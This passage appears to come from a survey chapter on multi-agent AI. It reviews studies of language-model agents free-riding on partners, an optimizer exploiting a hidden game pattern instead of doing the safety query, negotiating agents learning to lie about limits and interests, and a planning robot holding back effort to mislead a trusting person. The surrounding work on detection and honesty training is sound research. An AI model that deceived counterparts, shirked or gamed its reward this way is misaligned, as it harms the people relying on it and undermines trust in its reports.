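Economists call it moral hazard when someone can avoid a burdensome action because others cannot easily observe it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* gives the ring of agents described earlier an incentive of this kind. In the main version, two agents each have a set of options with visible values, and one option in each set is secretly unsafe. An agent can look up the other's unsafe option and post a warning, but it then loses 0.10 and gives up a local question worth 0.35. An agent's own correct final choice is worth 0.15, and both agents receive a further 0.50 if both choose correctly.

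If both agents query and use the warnings properly, each earns 0.55. If neither queries, each earns 0.35. An agent that queries alone ends with −0.10, while its partner earns 0.50. Unlike in the work-or-rest game, one worker is therefore not enough, and the main deterrent is the risk of querying alone. An agent expects to gain by querying only if it believes its partner is more than 90% likely to query.

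The experiments tested fourteen models with publicly available weights and four leading commercial models, and recorded each stage separately. The table shows some of the results, as percentages, before any special training.

| Model | Queried | Passed on the hazard | Team succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 22.2 |
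| Fable 5 | 26.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 59.0 | 52.7 | 27.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B IT | 77.8 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Random valid actions | 55.8 | 6.1 | 11.7 |

Eight of the fourteen open-weight models never achieved team success, but few of these failures are clear cases of shirking. Gemma-2-2B IT usually paid for the information and then failed to pass it on. Mistral NeMo 12B followed the required format only 7.4 per cent of the time, so its results provide almost no evidence about its willingness to help. A researcher who saw only the team's score could not have distinguished these failures from those of an agent that kept its local reward.

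A further test measured the incentive more directly. Scripted partners guaranteed that a query would bring team success, and the experimenter varied the query cost k and the agent's share α of the team reward. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should query when

α > 0.35 + k

Each of five models made 3,015 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 switched close to this boundary, with average errors of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030, respectively. Sol never queried just below the boundary and always queried just above it.

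Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 queried more than half the time at every setting. Fable queried in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where doing so reduced its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so a model can understand the incentive to shirk without following it. But Fable queried far less often when both agents acted freely, in only 5.6 per cent of episodes at a query cost of 0.15. Results from a single setting are therefore a poor measure of a model's willingness to help.

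### A counterexample: models that keep contributing

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found that some language models contributed to a common pool even when doing so could not benefit them. In the game, six players each start with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into the pool in each of ten rounds. Split equally, the target of 120 units is 20 per player. If the pool falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability.

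Five commercially deployed models played 3,950 games. Four contributed close to an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero. When scripted partners gave enough for the pool to reach its target without help, a model would have earned the most by contributing nothing, but every model still contributed. Most models contributed less at zero risk when they were prompted that only their own payoff mattered.

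These models had not trained on the game, so their contributions reflect the wording of the prompt and habits from earlier training. Further training for reward could change those contributions. To explore this, Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that tended to copy higher earners. When the whole population was one group of six, the smallest contributor did best and group success fell. In larger populations that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its share prevailed at moderate and high risk. Selection for reward can therefore bring back free-riding, depending on which agents meet and whom they copy.

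### Making reliance on a partner risky

Qu and colleagues try to prevent cost-driven free-riding with strategic risk aversion. An ordinary agent judges a strategy by its average payoff given the partner's usual behaviour, while a strategically risk-averse agent judges it as though an imagined adversary could change that behaviour to hurt the agent. Penalising the adversary for each departure from the partner's actual behaviour keeps the changes plausible.

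For a player with strategy x whose partner uses strategy y, the risk-adjusted value is

min over z of [U(x, z) + (1/τ) KL(z, y)]

Here z is the partner's altered behaviour and U is the player's ordinary expected payoff. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far z departs from y. The constant τ sets the degree of risk aversion. When τ is small, the penalty for departing from y is so heavy that the adversary changes almost nothing. The penalty shrinks as τ grows, and at large values the player prepares for something close to the worst case.

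In the work-or-rest game, suppose the partner works 90 per cent of the time and τ is 10. Resting has an ordinary value of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for working. But the adversary can make the imagined partner rest almost always, which reduces the payoff from resting to nearly 0, and the penalty for this change adds back only about 0.23. Working is still worth 0.6 because its value does not depend on the partner. With this much risk aversion, resting beats working only if the partner works at least about 99.8 per cent of the time.

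#### What the theorem guarantees

Qu and colleagues prove a limit on free-riding for games with two players, a finite number of actions, a symmetric shared reward and identical private costs. They also give each player a small bonus for randomness, whose size is ε. Let δ be the largest gap between the players' expected costs that a designer will accept. No equilibrium has a larger gap if

τ > 2(ε ln n + v)(c_max − c_min)² / (ε²δ²)

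where n is the number of actions, v is the range of possible payoffs, and c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest costs of an action.

The proof compares both players' objectives with a single worst-case problem. As τ grows, each objective approaches that problem, which has exactly one best strategy. Both players must then choose strategies close to that one, and therefore close to each other, so their costs cannot differ much. The argument relies on symmetry, because a robot and a person with different costs or abilities would have different worst-case problems.

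The bound is also very loose. In the work-or-rest game with ε = 0.2, the formula requires τ above roughly 1,200 to keep the cost gap below 0.1. Solving the same game numerically shows that the free-riding equilibria vanish before τ reaches 1. The theorem shows that enough risk aversion removes free-riding, but a designer would have to find a useful value of τ by experiment.

Removing free-riding can waste effort. With ε = 0.2 and very high risk aversion, both players work about 95 per cent of the time and earn about 1.2 between them, less than the 1.6 earned by a practised pair in which one works and the other idles. But they also earn about 1.2 with any partner trained the same way. When players from separately trained free-riding pairs are mixed, the new pairs average 1.1, and a quarter of them earn nothing.

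Where both players' efforts add up, risk aversion can benefit a familiar pair too. In the earlier example of two robots pushing an object one unit, Qu and colleagues show that each robot's average push becomes 1/(3 − τε/2). Without risk aversion, the average push is one third, the ordinary equilibrium. When τε = 1, it is 0.4, which is also the best equal effort. At higher values, the robots bring the object closer to its target, but each spends more effort than the improvement is worth to it.

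#### From the formula to a training algorithm

Finding the worst plausible partner exactly is impractical for neural networks, so Qu and colleagues train an adversary to play that role. Their algorithm, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), gives each agent an adversary that takes the partner's place during practice. After the two play a batch of episodes, the agent updates its policy to earn more reward, and the adversary updates its own policy to reduce the agent's reward. SRPO also penalizes the adversary for acting differently from the agent's real partner.

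The real partner learns at the same time and has its own adversary, so what counts as plausible behaviour keeps changing. An agent that relies on its partner does badly in practice because the adversary can learn to stop working. The easiest way for the agent to raise its reward is then to start working itself.

In the cooking game, Qu and colleagues trained 30 pairs with τ = 10 and the same randomness bonus as the standard agents. Both cooks contributed, the pairs scored higher than the standard pairs, and their scores changed little with unfamiliar partners. The agents still free-rode at low values of τ, but the free-riding disappeared as τ increased. Increasing the randomness bonus alone did not produce reliable cooperation in this game.

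The researchers also trained two chasers to catch a runner in a game of tag, with both chasers rewarded whenever either touched the runner. Chasers trained with SRPO did slightly worse with their training partner but much better with unfamiliar chasers and runners. In a simulated warehouse, the researchers trained teams of four robots and then tested teams of ten. The standard robots made far fewer deliveries as collisions increased, while the SRPO robots continued to coordinate.

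In a final test, pairs of language models debated mathematics problems over three rounds. Each model answered alone, then saw both answers and could revise its own. SRPO raised the share of problems that both models solved by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the pairing. Qu and colleagues trained each model only once per method and call these results preliminary. The test measured accuracy rather than effort, so it is stronger evidence that SRPO helps models resist a partner's mistakes than that it prevents free-riding.

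SRPO takes roughly twice as long to train as the standard method, although similar agents can share one adversary to reduce the extra time. A greater uncertainty is how well it prepares agents to work with people, because the adversary stays close to the behaviour of another trained agent, while people pause, misunderstand, try to teach and sometimes insist on doing a job alone. Qu and colleagues tested no human partners, and the language-model experiments described above included none either, so it is not yet known whether people would find an SRPO agent helpful or fair.

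### When individual credit works better

Rewarding agents for their own contributions is an alternative to making them wary of their partners. Zhang and colleagues estimated each turn's influence by averaging over similar turns in different attempts, then included it in the reward. They also rewarded the reasoning agent for discarding earlier work and starting again when that helped. Together with the corrected formula, these changes raised the MATH500 score from 74.4 with the original training to 78.4. The gain comes from all the changes combined, so it does not measure the effect of individual credit alone.

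Rewarding only the final result can lead agents to stop doing the work altogether. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an optimizer repeatedly rewrote Muse Spark 1.1's instructions to raise its overall score. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the query rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The optimized instructions exploited a pattern that the experimenter had deliberately built into the game without telling the agents: the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. Team success fell to 12.5 per cent when the experimenter broke that pattern, and to zero when the experimenter reversed it.

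The proposed remedy, CREDIT, replays several versions of an episode, each with and without the query. The versions look identical but contain different hidden hazards. A query earns credit only if it leads to a better result than the best alternative in every version, even after accounting for the downside of asking. With instructions trained this way, Muse queried every time and the team always succeeded, even when the pattern changed.

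Some of this effort was unnecessary. When the pattern was reversed, only 7.3 per cent of Muse's queries produced a better result than the best alternative without a query. Training had made the agent work reliably but had not taught it to recognize when the work was useful.

Individual credit suits this game because success requires both agents, so each query can determine whether they succeed. In the work-or-rest game, one worker is enough, so accurate credit trains the other player to rest. A designer therefore needs to know whether the partners' efforts complement or replace each other before choosing between better credit and strategic risk aversion.

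### When varied partners are not varied enough

Training with many different partners does not always stop an agent from free-riding. Qu and colleagues tried a well-known version of this training, fictitious co-play. They ran self-play ten times and saved an early, a middle and a final copy of the agent from each run. A new agent then trained with these 30 partners of varying skill. It still learned to free-ride, and it scored lower than the SRPO agents when paired with unfamiliar partners.

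Qu and colleagues attribute this to the pool, because separate self-play runs in the cooking game tended to produce similar policies. The small game suggests why more partners need not help. If an agent cannot tell which partner it has met, resting is the best reply to any pool in which partners work more than 60 per cent of the time on average. An agent trained with a hundred different hard-working partners would learn to rest, just as it would with one. Enough idle partners in the pool would make working worthwhile, but the designer would have to add them deliberately. SRPO generates such partners during training, when its adversary detects that the agent depends on someone else's work.

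## How negotiating agents learn to mislead

Negotiators can hide information that the other side wants, whereas the idle cooks in Overcooked had nothing to hide because each cook could see everything the other did. Most of the evidence on how agents exploit hidden information comes from programs bargaining with each other. Three of the studies below also put agents opposite people, but of these only the oldest used agents that had learned the game through reinforcement learning.

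### Demanding a worthless item

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, taught programs to haggle in English. Two players divide a set of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls, and each sees only its own values for them. The full set is worth 10 points to each player, but some items are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. If they fail to agree, both score nothing.

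A neural network first learned to imitate people from 5,808 human dialogues. It wrote fluently but compromised too readily. The researchers then had it practise against a frozen copy of itself, because the language drifted away from English when both sides learned. Reinforcement learning strengthened whatever wording led to higher scores.

The strongest version also planned ahead. Before each message, it drafted ten candidates, simulated five endings to the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score. The people in the collection were mostly honest, so an agent that only imitated them would seldom mislead, but one that ranks messages by score will send a misleading candidate if it scores highest.

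In one exchange, an agent and a person were dividing four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and everything else was worth nothing. To the person, each book was worth 1 point and each hat or ball 2. The agent first offered the person the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, falsely saying that the ball would give them nothing. The agent then said that it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. They agreed, and the agent scored 10 and the person 6.

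The agent had "conceded" four books that were worthless to it. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this and describe them as learned deceit, but this exchange alone does not establish that. An agent that is indifferent to books might ask for them for no reason, and an honest request for the hats might have led to the same deal, which has the highest combined score of any split. The researchers did not compare scores with and without such false demands, which they would have needed to do to show that the demand survived training because it worked.

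The agent also tended to open a message by agreeing and then make a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that opened with words such as "I agree" usually came near the end, and partners rarely haggled after them. The planner therefore predicted that this kind of opening would lead to a deal, but people found the agent's messages frustrating.

### Partners who walk away

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of the agent against the frozen imitator and against people who believed their partner was human. In each pair of scores below, the agent's average comes first, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

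| Version | Score against imitator | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the imitator, the version with both learning and planning won easily and almost always reached a deal. With people, its conversations lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitator, and more than four in ten ended without a deal. When people did agree to a deal, the agent scored 8.0 to their 7.1. Averaged over all its negotiations with people, however, it scored 4.6, no better than the imitator's 4.7. Its toughness lowered its human partners' average score to 4.2, from 5.8 with the imitator.

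The agent often rephrased the same demand every turn. This worked on the simulated partner, which eventually gave in, but people often preferred zero points to accepting the demand. They may also have had little money at stake. The people who supplied the training dialogues earned 15 cents for each, plus 5 cents for a maximum score, and if those who faced the agent were paid similarly, they had little reason to take a bad deal. Nothing suggests that people walked away because they had seen through a feigned interest, so the walkouts are evidence about stubbornness rather than deception.

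### Why a false claim pays

Suppose a seller knows whether a house has a garage and the buyer does not. The house is worth 10 to the buyer with a garage and 6 without one, and half of all such houses have one. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, model a naive listener who takes any stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε. If the buyer's initial belief in the garage is b, then after the seller claims that there is one it becomes

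(1 − ε)b / [(1 − ε)b + ε(1 − b)]

With b = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the belief rises to 0.9. A buyer who pays the expected value will pay 9.6 after the claim and 6.4 after a denial. Claiming a garage therefore earns the seller 3.2 more than denying it, whether or not the garage exists. If the seller's reward is the price, a learning algorithm reinforces the lie as much as the truth, and the seller learns to claim a garage every time. This requires no specific reward for deception, only a seller with private information, a buyer who updates on claims, and a reward that doesn't depend on whether the claims are true.

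The lie stops being profitable if buyers stop believing it. Once every seller claims to have a garage, the claim carries no information, and a buyer who realizes this pays 8. Sellers who do have a garage then lose 1.6. A frozen practice partner never adjusts, so the lie stays profitable for as long as training lasts. The plate-carrying robot exploited a trusting partner in the same way through its movements.

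### A model that became less honest

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested whether training a language model to earn a profit makes it less honest. Their agents mostly haggled over groceries such as rice, tuna and soap. The seller has a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and the gap between these limits is the surplus they can share. In each round, both agents name a price and send a message. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. If they never agree, neither gains anything.

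The researchers tested four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or each knew its own limit and the range in which the other's lay. Another language model, GPT-5.2, was given each conversation and both true limits, and scored how honest the agents were about their own limits. A score of 0 meant an outright lie, 1 a misleading but technically true claim, 2 withholding information without lying, 3 openness while pursuing one's own interest, and 4 full helpfulness even against one's own interest. In one negotiation, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

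Five models were already misleading before any special training. When one side knew both limits, that side's average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26. But the misleading talk did not help the informed side get a better deal. For example, when only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured about 70 per cent of the surplus as the buyer. The uninformed side often opened with an offer beyond the other's true limit, while the informed side conceded more than it needed to. These models may have picked up the habit of bluffing from human text without learning how to profit from it, which would not count as deception in the sense used here.

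Miceli-Barone and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model with about eight billion parameters. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. A small penalty discouraged it from drifting far from its original behaviour. They used two learning algorithms, so some of the results below are given in pairs, one for each algorithm.

A buyer that knew both limits learned to push the price down by about 45 per cent of the surplus against a frozen seller, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. A seller with the same advantage raised the price by 35 or 47 per cent of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. In the more extreme case, the average agreed price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to refuse. The share of negotiations in which the seller closed a deal also fell by 28 percentage points.

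In self-play, one model learned both roles at once, but having a partner that also learned was not enough to make lying pointless. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43 and the buyer became slightly more trusting. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour, and the pair reached fewer deals. With one algorithm, when only the buyer knew both limits, the two agents' combined gains fell from 90 to 83 per cent of the available surplus.

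The researchers tested whether the words mattered by removing the messages and letting the agents exchange only prices. The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared, so it had depended on its messages. The trained seller kept its advantage on the deals it closed, but in one condition its deal rate fell from 63 to 2.5 per cent. The seller's gains came mainly from aggressive offers. In a sample conversation, the self-play model also changed only its prices, while its messages remained almost the same bland pleasantries as before training. The judge's input included both prices and messages, so it may have scored some hard bargaining as dishonesty.

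The buyer is therefore the clearer case of learned deception. Even there, the seller's honesty score fell by about 0.1 in one condition although the seller was frozen, so small differences on this scale mean little. A second language-model judge ranked the experiments in nearly the same order but distinguished lying from misleading differently, a problem that affects most attempts to score lies. The drop in honesty also appeared with goods costing up to $10,000. But the experiments trained only one small model, in one-off negotiations without people.

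### Lying, reputation and the share of the gains

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 language models in negotiation exercises adapted from business-school courses. The models had not trained on these exercises. Each side had private instructions and a fallback if the talks failed. The researchers measured how the two sides divided the gains beyond their fallbacks. Language-model judges identified lies and rated each negotiator's reputation without being told which models were negotiating.

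Lie rates were 11.3 per cent for Grok-4, 31.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 39.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Negotiators that lied more than their opponents tended to take more of the gains. An increase of one standard deviation in a negotiator's lead in lying was associated with 1.9 percentage points more of the total, while the same increase in its lead in reputation was associated with 1.8 points less. Both correlations are small. Grok-4 negotiated competitively with one of the lower lie rates, so a model can do well without lying often.

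GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 received the highest reputation scores, with Gemini 3 Pro close behind, even though GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro lied in a third or more of cases. The scores in these transcripts evidently reflect something other than honesty, perhaps courtesy or a willingness to concede, which would also explain why higher scores went with smaller shares.

Many models lied more when they bargained only over price. The lie rate of o4-mini-high rose from 6.4 per cent in negotiations over several issues to 46.8 per cent in a negotiation over price alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 23.3 to 50.4 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator bargaining only over price has little to offer except claims about costs, urgency and rival bids, which the other side cannot check. With several issues, a negotiator can also gain by trading something it values little for something it values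 more, and may do better by revealing its preferences.

Business students who had just taken a negotiation course also negotiated against GPT-5. In a property sale where only the price was negotiable, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the gains on average. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8 per cent, but their lead was not statistically significant. These results show that a language model can compete with trained people, but not that it lied to do so.

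### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Agents can also learn without any change to the underlying model. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had language models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and schedule. Another model played the client and chose a winner based only on the bidders' statements, while an auditor with access to the profiles counted false claims. After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

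With no guidance about honesty, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent after the rewrite, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent. The other five models also won more and lied in more of their turns. But even before any rewriting, all six models made at least one false claim in at least 84 per cent of sessions. The experiment therefore shows agents that already lied doing so more often and bidding more effectively, rather than honest agents learning to lie.

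Ying and colleagues also told some bidders to favour honest strategies and others to favour deceptive ones. They then tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. The deceptive strategies of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max won all nine, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won about two thirds. They conclude that deception transfers better because a convincing exaggeration works for any contract, while an honest pitch depends on the bidder's real strengths.

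The honesty-guided bidders still made many false claims, though. Gemini and Kimi K2 told falsehoods in a smaller share of their turns, but made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with fewer than four under neutral guidance. The comparison is therefore between two mixtures of truth and lies, and it depends on a client that cannot verify anything. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals cannot displace, but their bidders rewrote their own instructions only once, which is too little to show stability.

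### Keeping a deal and telling the truth

Some negotiators promise future actions instead of dividing items immediately. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a conquest game based on *Risk* in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two regions and sees only nearby territory. Players can negotiate in private, promise not to attack and send each other troops, but promises are not binding.

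Forty people played 82 games, each against three language-model agents. They kept 65.4 per cent of their agreements. A mixed group of agents playing from the same starting positions kept 70.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best players, kept 77.7 per cent, significantly more than people. People were therefore less reliable partners than this strong model, but not clearly less reliable than the mixed group.

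Gemini also sent deceptive messages more often, in 31.2 per cent of negotiations compared with 20.2 per cent for the mixed group. An agent can keep most of its promises while lying about its goals. The researchers identified deception by comparing the agents' messages with their private written reasoning. People left no such reasoning, so the researchers could not tell whether people lied more or less than the agents.

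The researchers then prompted an agent to deceive when necessary. Its deception rate rose from 21.1 to 83.0 per cent, the share of agreements it kept fell from 70.6 to 62.2 per cent, and its win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. Prompting it to demand better terms raised the win rate to 30.9 per cent, as did prompting it to seek more troops from opponents, so most of the gain was possible without an instruction to deceive. All of these wins were against other language models, which had accepted most proposals without a counter-offer. The people in the study bargained harder, so they might have been more difficult to exploit.

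### Agents that did not learn to deceive

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser created a game in which deception seemed likely to be useful but mostly did not appear. Four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of a map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one neutral green player harvests trees. Blue players cannot tell which team anyone else is on, while the red player can identify everyone in view. Players cannot talk, so the red player has to deceive through movement and shooting, for example by acting like the green player.

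The researchers trained four sets of agents with only the game's own rewards and four in which red also received a bonus for misleading others. The bonus depends on how an action would change an observer's belief about the player's team. If red would take action a with probability π_red(a), and a player of team z would take it with probability π_z(a), the observer multiplies their belief that the player is red by

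ρ = π_red(a) / Σ_z π_z(a) P(z)

where P(z) is the observer's current belief that the player belongs to team z. The bonus is −log ρ, so red gains when an action makes it look less red. Suppose an observer thinks that a player has a 25 per cent chance of being red, and sees an action that red players take 10 per cent of the time and others 40 per cent. Then ρ is about 0.31, the observer's belief falls to about 8 per cent, and red receives a bonus of about 1.2 before scaling.

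With the bonus, red learned to hide its role. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles, worse than the 0.659 they could have achieved by counting how many players each team had. Red's average score improved only from −8.71 to −7.21, where a loss scores −10. Without the bonus, blue players assigned 0.707 to the true roles and red did not learn a deceptive strategy. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that either deception was worth less to red than they had expected, or an effective deception was too hard to learn.

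The green players, who had no bonus in either group, became increasingly deceptive. The researchers suspect that red players' attempts to pass as green made blue players hostile to anyone who looked green, so green players had to disguise themselves to survive.

Several differences may explain why the bargaining agents learned to mislead so readily. A language model has been trained on text containing many bluffs and can produce one in a sentence, whereas the red player had to discover a long sequence of movements from scratch. A negotiator also learns within a few turns whether a claim worked. The red player lost most of its games in both groups, so it had few successes to learn from. Leibo and colleagues found something similar with their wolves and apple-gatherers, whose good behavior depended partly on how hard the alternative was to learn.

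Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because language models do not always learn to lie more either. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents whose company would profit by denying a customer something they are owed. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to, and the tests count only the cases it answers correctly. The agent then receives a private business goal that does not mention lying. Eighteen models differed widely in how often they lied, but in further training, no reward that favoured the business raised the rate of lying by more than noise.

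That result conflicts with the one from the grocery bargainers, and the reason is unclear. Earlier safety training may strongly discourage plain falsehoods, such as denying a documented right to a refund. Calling a high price fair is not a plain falsehood, so a bargaining model has more ways to mislead without telling the kind of lie it has learned to avoid.

### Rewarding honesty

Miceli-Barone and colleagues call for honesty constraints or anti-deception training before anyone deploys negotiators trained for profit, but they did not test either. Abdulhai and colleagues tested such safeguards in four kinds of conversation, including one about persuading a buyer to view a house. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares what a listener believes after each statement with the truth.

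The garage example shows why belief misalignment compares the listener's belief with the truth. If the house has no garage, a lie raises the buyer's belief in one from 0.5 to 0.9, and an honest answer lowers it to 0.1. Both change the belief by 0.4, so a measure of belief change alone would score them the same. The distance from the truth is 0.9 after the lie and 0.1 after the honest answer. If the seller says nothing, the distance stays at 0.5, so the measure also registers silence. Belief misalignment matched human judgments of deception better than the five other measures the researchers tried.

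Under ordinary instructions, the models tested were deceptive in about 26 per cent of their turns. Reinforcement learning over whole conversations, with a reward for reducing deception, produced a model that was 77.6 per cent less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models. A language model played the listener, so the trained speaker may have learned what that listener tends to believe, which may differ from what a person would believe. Training aimed at honesty also significantly lowered the rate of lying in the customer-service experiments.

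Both results require someone who knows the truth during training. A developer can arrange that when claims are about a house's listed features or a customer's written entitlement. It is harder when claims are about the agent's own preferences, although a developer who sets those preferences can check these claims too.

### Making agents meet again

A liar has more to lose if its partner will remember the lie, but there is little evidence that this restrains negotiating agents. The bargaining model of Miceli-Barone and colleagues had no memory of earlier negotiations, and the business-school models earned good reputations while lying often. In the conquest game, agents that dealt with only one opponent kept 77.0 per cent of their agreements instead of 70.6 per cent. Their win rate fell from 22.2 to 16.7 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Repeated dealings seem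 to make agents keep more promises. It is unclear whether they also reduce undiscovered lies, since a partner cannot remember a lie it never detected.

### Checking an offer before accepting it

A recipient can instead estimate what an offer would be worth if the sender broke it. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to build a deception detector for *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The detector translates a message into the moves it proposes, then calculates three quantities using the value estimates of CICERO, a Meta program that plays at a human level.

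The "bait" is how much the recipient would gain by following the proposal if the sender kept their word. The "switch" is how much the recipient would lose if they followed it and the sender betrayed them instead of keeping their word. The "edge" is how much the sender would gain if the recipient followed the proposal while the sender followed a different plan. Suppose the recipient's position is worth 0.30 if they ignore the proposal, 0.40 if both players follow it and 0.15 if the sender betrays them. The bait is then 0.10 and the switch 0.25. If the sender's position would rise from 0.30 to 0.38 when only the recipient follows the proposal, the edge is 0.08. A trained classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message.

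The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had marked 80 of the messages as lies. It caught 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm, for a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.238. A language model that judged the messages directly caught more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5 per cent of all messages, so a player would soon learn to ignore it. In a larger set of games with both people and CICERO, human reviewers confirmed 72.7 per cent of the detector's warnings.

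Two thirds of the missed lies contained no explicit proposal that the detector could evaluate. Wongkamjan and colleagues have also not tried the detector in live play, where a warning might save a player from a trap or spoil an honest alliance. The method would also be hard to apply to the division of books and hats. The agent that asked for worthless books kept its side of the final deal, and a detector would need to know what the books were worth to the agent to expose the pretence, but the game hides that information.

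## How a robot's movements can mislead a person into working harder

Unlike a negotiating agent, a robot that misleads through movement usually has to give up some progress on the task, by doing less than it could or by undoing work. Losey and Sadigh calculated when that sacrifice is worthwhile. Their simulated robots planned with a model of the person instead of learning by trial and error, and the best plan depended on that model.

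### Four models of the person

In these games the robot knows both rewards, while the person knows only their own. What the person lacks is the robot's effort weight, the constant that sets how much its own effort lowers its score. They start with some belief about this weight and revise it as they watch the robot. Losey and Sadigh compare four models of such a person:

- An informed person already knows the weight. Both sides follow a Nash equilibrium, and the robot cannot mislead anyone about it.
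- A person who is teachable at will believes whatever weight suits the robot best, without needing any evidence.
- A fully rational person does not know the weight but realizes that the robot may choose its actions to influence them, and allows for this when drawing conclusions.
- A trusting person learns from the robot's actions but assumes that it acts just as it would if they already knew its weight.

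Here, a person trusts the robot if they don't consider that it might be choosing its movements to influence them. They may well still think it is weak or lazy.

This lets the robot steer the person's belief. For every possible weight, the robot computes what an honest robot with that weight would do. It can then predict how each of its own actions would change the person's belief, and what the person would do next. The belief becomes part of the state of the task, like the number of plates on the table, so the robot can plan with standard methods for a single decision-maker. The robot and person resemble what engineers call an underactuated system, in which some moving parts have no motor. For example, a cart can swing a pole hinged to its top only by moving itself. Similarly, the robot can get the person to carry plates only through what it does with the plates.

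### The plates, worked through

In the plate-carrying example, each side's score is

N − θ(u_1² + u_2²)

where N is the number of plates on the table at the end, u_1 and u_2 are the plates that side fetched in each round, and θ is its effort weight, 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

When the robot fetches all four plates for an informed person, it scores 4 − 0.2(4 + 4) = 2.4 and the person scores 4. When it fetches one plate and leaves a trusting person to fetch two in the second round, it scores 3 − 0.2(1) = 2.8 and the person scores 3 − 0.25(4) = 2.

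The person therefore loses 2 points, one for the missing plate and one for the carrying. The robot gains only 0.4, so the pair's combined score falls from 6.4 to 4.8.

Fetching a single plate is convincing because an honest robot with a higher weight, θ, would do the same. Carrying alone, an honest robot earns 2 − 4θ in a round by fetching two plates, 1 − θ by fetching one and nothing by resting. It therefore fetches two if θ is below one third, one if θ is between one third and 1, and none if θ is above 1. If the person began by thinking all weights from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, their average estimate after seeing the robot fetch one plate is two thirds, more than three times the true value.

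Holding back benefits the robot only because the person holds this false belief. A person who knew the true weight would have waited for the robot to fetch two plates in the second round. The robot would then have scored 3 − 0.2(1 + 4) = 2, less than the 2.4 it scores by working normally from the start. Holding back is therefore deception as defined earlier, although it came from planning rather than training.

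In this example, however, the person's own score gives them no reason to step in. A person who believes the weight is two thirds should expect the robot to fetch one more plate if they wait. They would then have two plates on the table with no effort, for a score of 2, the same as if they fetched two themselves. The result relies on the assumption that both sides expect the same equilibrium, the one in which the person carries, and Losey and Sadigh acknowledge that real pairs may not coordinate in this way.

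### When suspicion protects the person

A fully rational person considers what a robot would do if it expected to influence them. Such a robot earns 4 − 8θ by fetching all four plates and 3 − θ by fetching one and leaving two to the person. It does better by fetching one whenever its weight θ is above one seventh, so seeing it fetch only one plate is weaker evidence of a high weight than a trusting person supposes. With the same starting belief, the rational person's average estimate of the weight is four sevenths. That is still above one third, so they fetch two plates and end up with the same 2 points as a trusting person.

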